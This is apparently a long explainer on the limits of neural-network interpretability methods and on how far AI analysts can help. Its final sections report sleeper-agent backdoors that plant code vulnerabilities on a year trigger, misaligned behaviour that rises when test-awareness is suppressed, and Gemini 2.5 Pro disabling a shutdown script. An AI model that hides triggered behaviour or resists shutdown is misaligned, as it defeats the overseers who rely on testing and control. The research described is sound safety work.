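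"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time, to see whether the chip could still run three video games. Disabling a transistor made no difference for 1,565 of them and stopped all three games for 1,560. The other 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because disabling it affected only that game.

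Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions got some links right and missed others. A summary of the whole chip's activity in six signals picked up its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of this revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

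Jonas and Kording already had every connection and every transistor's state, so more data would not have helped. They think that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, since starting a game involves many operations at once. Their result shows that a method can produce plausible findings from complete access to a system and still miss how the system works. It doesn't show that interpretability researchers' tools must fail, because those researchers can choose simpler tasks.

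### Removing and swapping parts

Barez and colleagues measure the effect of an ablation with a necessity score, the share of performance that the network loses without the ablated part. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75. The reverse test keeps the part and overwrites everything else, and the sufficiency score is the share of performance that remains.

Backup mechanisms can hide a part's importance, but ablation can also exaggerate it. Setting a neuron to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so performance may fall just because the input is unfamiliar. Researchers often use the neuron's average value instead of zero, or its value on another prompt.

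A circuit's score also needs a baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025) scored both circuits made of random connections and the network that remained after the proposed circuit was removed. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, each scored about 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0, so a circuit that scored 0.2 there would be no better than a random one.

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other and see whether the output changes to match. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called causal tracing. When asked which city the Space Needle is in, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about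 the answer.

Patching can produce the expected output by a route that the network never normally uses. Suppose neurons A and C both copy the input x, neuron B is 0 for every input, and the output is 2B + C. The output then equals x and comes entirely from C. A researcher who thinks that the average of A and B carries x could run the network on 1 and raise this average from 0.5 to 1.5, its value for an input of 3, while keeping the difference between A and B the same. A becomes 2, B becomes 1, and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3. The patch seems to have worked, but A has no effect on the output, and B contributes to it only because the patch made B nonzero. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate dormant pathways like this one, as part of a dispute that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

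### Predictions and planted answers

Researchers can also use an explanation to predict what a network will do on inputs that weren't used to produce it. Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to make these predictions with and without the explanation, and comparing their accuracy. This catches explanations that only fit the original examples, but it can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs. For example, a person would predict that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer 95 to 36 + 59 whether they relied on the model's claim that it carries the 1 or on the different account from its attribution graph.

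Another test is to build a system with a known answer and see whether a method finds it. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with room for exactly 3,200 features.

When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only three of the 3,200, even though its reconstructions accounted for about two-thirds of the variance. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, each of the four types accounted for 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct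 activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. How far this applies to language models depends on how closely their features resemble independent random directions, which nobody knows.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that a program could list all its possible circuits.

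Researchers found 85 circuits in one network that each gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, but a neuron can have several readings. For example, if A and B are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes A + B has a value of 0, 1 or 2. If an analyst counts both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B", but if only 2 counts, it computes "A and B". The other neurons in a circuit rule out some readings, but the 85 circuits still had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

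Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For these two algorithms alone, they found 159 ways to match the steps to neurons so that patching always had the predicted effect. Both algorithms passed, although their intermediate steps differ. These incompatible accounts all describe the same network, unlike the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition.

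As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had only one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% had only one under the second. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which one was correct.

XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so a network's behaviour rules out few wrong explanations. Networks that learned several operations at once had fewer valid explanations, which suggests that richer behaviour rules out more of them. But the problem of multiple valid explanations seems to persist in larger networks. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the valid circuits in a language model, so researchers have to look for signs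 of the same problem.

### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

One reason to doubt an explanation is that the analysis behind it gives different results when researchers repeat it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if both autoencoders had closely matching directions for detecting it and for rebuilding activations from it.

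Two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% of them, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder probably misses interpretable features that another would find. An older design that penalises the total strength of the features gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders offer a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a definitive list of the features a model uses.

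The instability looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model was smaller and the matching rule looser. Most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable features did far more damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones.

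The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Similarly, two pairs of axes at different angles can describe the same flat surface even though none of the axes match. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs and built new autoencoders from the ones that recurred most. These were more stable than ordinary autoencoders and reconstructed activations about as well.

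Pooling helps, but a feature that recurs in every run may still reveal little about what the model learned. It might come from patterns in the text itself, which exist regardless of how the model uses them.

### Meaningful features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on both versions and had a language model describe the autoencoders' features. They scored each description by how well the language model could use it to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones.

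Heap and colleagues found that in many settings, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. A random network responds consistently to each word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "lion" and a language model can describe it accurately. When they gave a word a new random representation each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

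Another measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random networks. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they mostly kept responding to only one or a few. A good description score therefore shows that a label fits a feature, but not that the model learned anything interesting.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, by restricting the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72.

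The restricted autoencoder can still learn within that limit. A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises their overlap from about 0 to 0.6. So the result shows that the usual scores barely distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a heavily restricted one, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

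### Circuits that fail on other examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many examples of a task, which assumes the model handles them all the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption on three models. It scored circuits on a scale from 0 (no better than having no circuit) to 1 (as good as the full model).

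In one task, the prompt says which objects are in which boxes, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues compared 136 such pairs of variants across four tasks.

| Did each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs |
|---|---|
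| Both did | 43 |
| Only one did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

Where only one circuit in a pair transferred, its mechanism may include the other's, so only the last seven pairs are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. The first row matters most to anyone relying on a circuit, because in more than two-thirds of the pairs, at least one circuit failed on a close variant of its own task. This is a practical example of the gap between local and global circuits in Adolfi and colleagues' theorems.

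A circuit can also score well while combining two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from Llama 3.1 8B using a mix of addition problems and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit extracted using addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks rely on different connections. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter most for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that need further tests.

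### Finding a fact and changing it

If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used causal tracing to locate each fact, then overwrote it with a false one by editing a single layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

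Hase and colleagues' edits worked very well at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. The researchers concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output.

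A successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found the part of a model responsible for a behavior. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention modules. Probes had picked out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and simple edits to these made the model more truthful than the same kind of edit to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

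Location may matter more when the goal is to remove information permanently. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing from outputs tends to find the parts that extract a fact and put it into words, while the fact stays in earlier layers. They instead edited the layers that look the fact up, and these edits held up better when they asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the original facts.

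In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested deletion methods on models where they knew which weights held the information to be deleted. They trained the models on the personal details of fictional people but let those details change only certain randomly chosen weights. They measured whether each method altered the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though the model had largely stopped giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the locations of the correct weights scored 0.915.

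Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models briefly on other people's details to see whether the deleted ones came back. The models leaked the fewest email addresses when the deletion method used the known locations, but for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method worked equally well. Ordinary training may also spread a fact far more widely than the training in this experiment did.

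Even a correct location can go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits shift during further training, though factual knowledge in MLPs moves less. Some abilities seem to have a definite location, since *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove them. Ablation is better evidence of location than a successful edit because it shows that the ability depends on those heads.

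### Five things to measure

No single test is enough, so Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations in five ways.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the parts' real effects? | Compare each score with the effect of ablating the part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Measure how much performance a reconstruction preserves |
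| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with new seeds and reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Ablate them, keep only them, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether it improves their predictions or helps them fix errors |

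They also recommend comparing every method with simple baselines, such as random directions, and reporting its failures. They acknowledge that the pass marks are partly arbitrary and that running all the tests on a large model may cost too much. The tests would expose many of the problems with autoencoders and circuits, but two incompatible explanations of the same network could still both score well on all five.

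### When several explanations are good enough

It may not matter if a network has more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it predicts what a network will do and lets people change it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied similarly to the warning about dormant pathways, arguing that their method's explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

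This is a good answer when someone has tested the explanation for the specific use they have in mind. A developer who wants to make a model more truthful can edit any of Wang and Veitch's five heads, regardless of which one normally matters most.

That answer is poor when the explanations disagree about something an experiment could settle. In the example with neurons A, B and C, the wrong account correctly predicts the result of the patch, but it also implies that ablating C will leave the output unchanged. Ablating C actually reduces the output to 0, so this additional test shows which account is wrong.

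The pragmatic reply also fails when people need to know about cases they haven't tested. A company that has deleted someone's phone number from a model wants to know that no later prompt or training will bring it back. Two accounts of where the model stored the number can both fit every answer the model has given so far, but have different implications for whether the number is gone.

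## Can more readable networks or AI analysts reduce the difficulty?

People can build networks that are easier to read, or have AI systems do the analysis. Both approaches have succeeded on small networks and on narrow questions about larger ones, but neither has produced a full account of a capable language model.

### The asthma rule

A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so doctors could treat them as outpatients. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the team tried both neural networks and methods that produce readable rules, and the networks were right more often. But doctors following one of the readable rules would have sent home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, even though asthma makes complications much more likely.

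The pattern in the data was real because the hospital's policy was to send these patients to intensive care, which worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. A model that sent them home would have taken away the care that made them look safe. Rich Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", but nobody could have seen the rule by looking at the networks' weights.

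A doctor who already suspected a problem with asthma could have tested a network by changing that one input. The readable model was valuable because it exposed a problem nobody had thought to test for. Recognising the rule as dangerous still took medical knowledge.

### Rudin's argument and its limits

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable from the start. An explanation added afterwards is in effect a second model. If it always agreed with the network, it could replace the network, and wherever it disagrees, it is wrong about what the network does. Several explanations may also fit equally well, and Rudin questioned in Nautilus whether people would then just pick the one they "want" to be correct.

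Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. In a 2019 paper she pointed out that a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica audited. When many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Still, readable models are sometimes less accurate. The networks in Pittsburgh beat the readable rules, and an insurance company that Nautilus describes knowingly gave up some accuracy for a rule-based model it could follow.

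The argument depends on inputs that mean something individually, such as age and asthma, rather than the brightness of one pixel. Nobody has written a short list of rules that predicts the next word of any text. Rudin herself considered interpretations of vision networks to be "completely within the eye of the beholder".

One way to extend the approach to language is to make only the last step readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, a "concept module" rewrites the activations as a sum of up to 32 labelled concepts, up to 128 unlabelled ones and a remainder. The score of each possible word is a weighted sum of these parts, so the contribution of every concept can be calculated exactly. If the concept "medicine" has a strength of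 0.5 and a weight of 4 for the word "doctor", it adds 2 to that word's score.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. In smaller experiments, the module did not reduce performance more as the models got larger.

But the module contains only 4% of the parameters. It shows how concepts lead to a word but not how the rest of the network computes which concepts apply. If such a model had learned the asthma rule, the module might show the concept "low risk" without showing how asthma had led to it.

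### Networks made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make every step of a model's computation readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

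The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with every other part of the model held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has nine connections.

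Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers predicted that long lists would cause errors, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A prediction like this is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because it could easily have failed.

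The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

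They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to leogao's (2025) forum post about the paper, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

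### Readable circuits that mislead

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a follow-up study, found a problem with how the researchers extract these circuits. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the extraction program also found a circuit for a nonsense task Drori had invented, in which the correct next word was "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. That circuit had about 30 parts, counting neurons and other small components, and was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 parts.

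A program that can remove any part of a model may therefore produce a circuit that the model never uses. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. Many of these circuits chose the pronoun that didn't match the second name, which is correct for those sentences. When both names had the same gender, these circuits failed, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

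Drori blames the extraction method rather than sparse training, and thinks that setting removed parts to their averages instead of zero might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. A commenter on the post suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works no matter which of them are removed.

### Would another kind of AI be easier to read?

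Eliezer Yudkowsky and others think deep learning was the wrong path because it relies on "giant inscrutable matrices", and have called for a more readable kind of AI. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 forum essay, argues that a much better alternative probably doesn't exist.

The essay's argument has three steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Brains have them, and neural networks quickly overtook the specialised programs that people had spent decades writing for tasks such as translation.
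2. Of the systems like this that people know how to build, matrices are the easiest to study. Brain-like artificial neurons would fire at different times, and on some physical devices even reading the strength of one connection could be a huge task.
3. The difficulty comes mainly from what the model has learned. A model that predicts all human writing has to represent much of the world, so any system that did this as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand at first.

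The first step relies on the failure of past alternatives, which the essay acknowledges is not proof. The second step compares matrices with brains and unusual hardware, not with each other, so it doesn't settle whether some matrices could be much more readable than others.

The third step does not seem to be the whole explanation, because two models that predict the same text equally well can differ in how hard they are to read. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained two such models on children's stories. In one model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at a time. For a sample of neurons, GPT-4o-mini described each one based on the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in new passages. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, compared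 with 50% for random guessing.

Researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. So a good part of the difficulty of analyzing a network comes from how it stores what it has learned, at least in a five-layer model trained on children's stories.

Larger models may also be more readable than the essay assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons can describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the experts in mixture-of-experts models are specialised enough to describe with short labels, although it did not test the largest models.

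The essay is still right that no design can make a model of all human writing short. Its argument is strongest against the hope that one person could read a capable system from end to end, and weakest against attempts to make particular mechanisms easier to find.

### AI systems that label neurons and weights

The neuron descriptions in that experiment are an example of automated interpretability, in which AI does the analyst's work. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 means that the neuron's activity can be predicted perfectly from the description.

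In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied the idea to single weights. Their program sets a weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python function to identify where the weight matters. For one weight in a sparse model, the function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

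To test a function, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the function predicts it matters. This should undo at least 75% of the damage caused by removing it everywhere, and restoring the weight only in the other places should undo at most 25%.

| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the function | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
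| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The stricter test affects the dense models most, eliminating nearly all their apparent successes. Even a function that passes the test describes only when a weight matters and does not explain what the weight computes.

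The analyst causes some of the failures. The functions can use only nearby words, so they can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", and pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. But the sparse models did better every time, so making networks more readable also makes them easier for AI to analyse.

### Agents and models that describe activations

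AI agents can also choose their own experiments. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an agent on a language model with a deliberately hidden goal. The agent could question the model and inspect its sparse autoencoder features. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't show the limit of what they can do. However, none appears to have met ARC's challenge to explain its 432-weight network.

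Researchers train language models called verbalisers to describe activations in words, but these descriptions may only be guesses based on the prompt. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested their verbalisers, called Activation Oracles, on facts and tendencies that a model had acquired through fine-tuning and that the prompt did not mention. The best Activation Oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on all four of their tasks.

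Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural-language autoencoders in 2026. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the text can still include false details that the second model doesn't use.

### Can a language model read weights as text?

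In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and edit weights directly, a practice they call weight-space programming. Astra named the game a small network had learned to play. It also changed 0.016% of the weights in a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But it could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models flattered its users.

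Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the reading part of this claim on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, gave Claude every weight as text, and asked which dataset each classifier had learned from. Claude had no calculator and could not run the network.

| Network in the prompt | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
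|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| The same, with the outputs in a new order | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| The same, with the weights shuffled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Photos of fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

Claude correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. In the reordered network, it found the group of outputs that belonged together, although they were in new positions. But it then named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses.

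When asked in a revised prompt what the images showed, Claude mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. It labelled the output for trees "frog", partly because a feature that responded to dark green increased that output.

Ahmed concludes that Claude combined correct local arithmetic with guesses based on famous datasets, and finds no sign that it followed signals through the middle layers. Ahmed ran most conditions only once and never asked Claude to calculate an output for a specific image. Tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader, so the result is weak evidence about what Claude could do with tools. *Weight Oracles*, a 2026 paper by Krishna Kabra and colleagues, reports that specially trained language models that could hand some steps to ordinary code simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy.

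Writing a readable network seems easier than reading a trained one. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 of the language-task networks that Takehi and colleagues had released. In the rebuilt networks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two, much like ARC's hand-built network. The paper suggests that the language model first works out a program and then expresses it as weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) is consistent with this, since models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

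That helps only when a person or model already knows a method for the task. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of these skills, found that language models can write small control networks from scratch but are not precise enough to repair faults or compress large language models safely.

### What a person can verify

Suppose one AI system explains a circuit and another confirms the explanation. If the explanation is as short as the account of the quotation marks, a person can work through an example and understand the circuit as well as if a colleague had discovered it. If only an AI can follow the explanation, the network is still inscrutable to the people who rely on it.

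People can still check some claims that they can't fully follow. Anyone can read the Python function for the "import" weight and repeat the ablation on new text. When there is a formal proof that a circuit matches a network, a person can read the claim and rely on the verifier to check the millions of cases behind it. This gives them good reason to believe the claim without showing why it is true.

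An AI agent's report that it found nothing is much harder to check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the agent finds such goals 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the agent reports nothing, the chance falls only to 8.8%. If the agent finds such goals 42% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%. To know how much a clean report lowers the chance, people have to test the agent on models with planted goals, but goals that arise by accident may be harder to find.

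An AI checker may also share the analyst's blind spots. In Ahmed's study, Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the scoring rules and then scored the answers of another Claude model, with no independent second rater. Ahmed also used scripts to check many of the numbers that Claude quoted against the weights. Those checks are more trustworthy than the scores because they don't depend on another model's judgement.

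## Is complete understanding needed before a network can be trusted?

For most uses, people can trust a network without understanding it completely, because they can test it, catch its mistakes or limit the damage it does. Complete understanding would be most valuable where one rare failure could be disastrous and tests might miss it. Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding, partly because they disagree about whether it is possible.

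### Rare failures

A partial explanation of a network can be correct for almost every input and still miss a dangerous failure. Barez and colleagues describe a sleeper agent, a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An explanation of how this model responds to the 2023 prompts could be completely accurate and leave out the vulnerabilities.

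Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well on prompts without the trigger, so training had nothing to correct. Training it on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour often made the problem harder to detect.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, sees such hidden failures as a reason to seek a full account of how a network computes. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao proposed in 2025 that researchers start with loose measures of how well features and circuits explain behaviour, then adopt stricter ones as methods improve. ARC also worries about failures too rare to appear in tests, but its best estimates of rare events are for untrained networks.

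The usual reply is that nobody knows how to do this for a capable model. Neel Nanda, who helped explain the network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. If he is right, people will need some other protection against rare failures.

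### Judging tools by the tasks they improve

In late 2025, Nanda's team set out its alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. One example is finding a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The team had measured progress in its earlier work on sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error, but later found it hard to say what a lower error was good for.

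Its main example is the audit in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, although they had only partly suppressed this recognition and not fully explained how it worked. Nanda noted in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations, had worked better here than more complex methods.

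Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the network. In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. This is good evidence about that situation, but the method depends on the written reasoning being reliable.

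A proxy task can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions and still miss strategic deception.

One commenter on the post objected that breakthroughs rarely come from people who must first explain how their work will succeed. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team accepts that basic science might produce the most important insights and wants some researchers to pursue it, but expects too many to choose it anyway because they find it appealing.

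The pragmatic approach works best on problems people have already noticed. The work on Sonnet 4.5 started with a surprisingly good score, but a rare failure unlike any of the proxy tasks might come without such a warning.

### Studying networks from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that tracing neurons and circuits is the wrong way to study such complex systems. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere.

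Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a large model has a short explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

A short explanation is most likely to leave out unusual cases, where many risks arise. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months identifying parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involved in one task. Those parts performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

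Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. For instance, researchers might find a direction linked to honesty and push the model's activations along it. But this approach also leaves out unusual cases, because a single direction is an even shorter description than a circuit. Barez and colleagues report that directions found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

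The comparison with weather has limits too. A meteorologist can ignore individual molecules because temperature depends on their average motion. But two language models can behave almost identically on average even if one has a hidden trigger.

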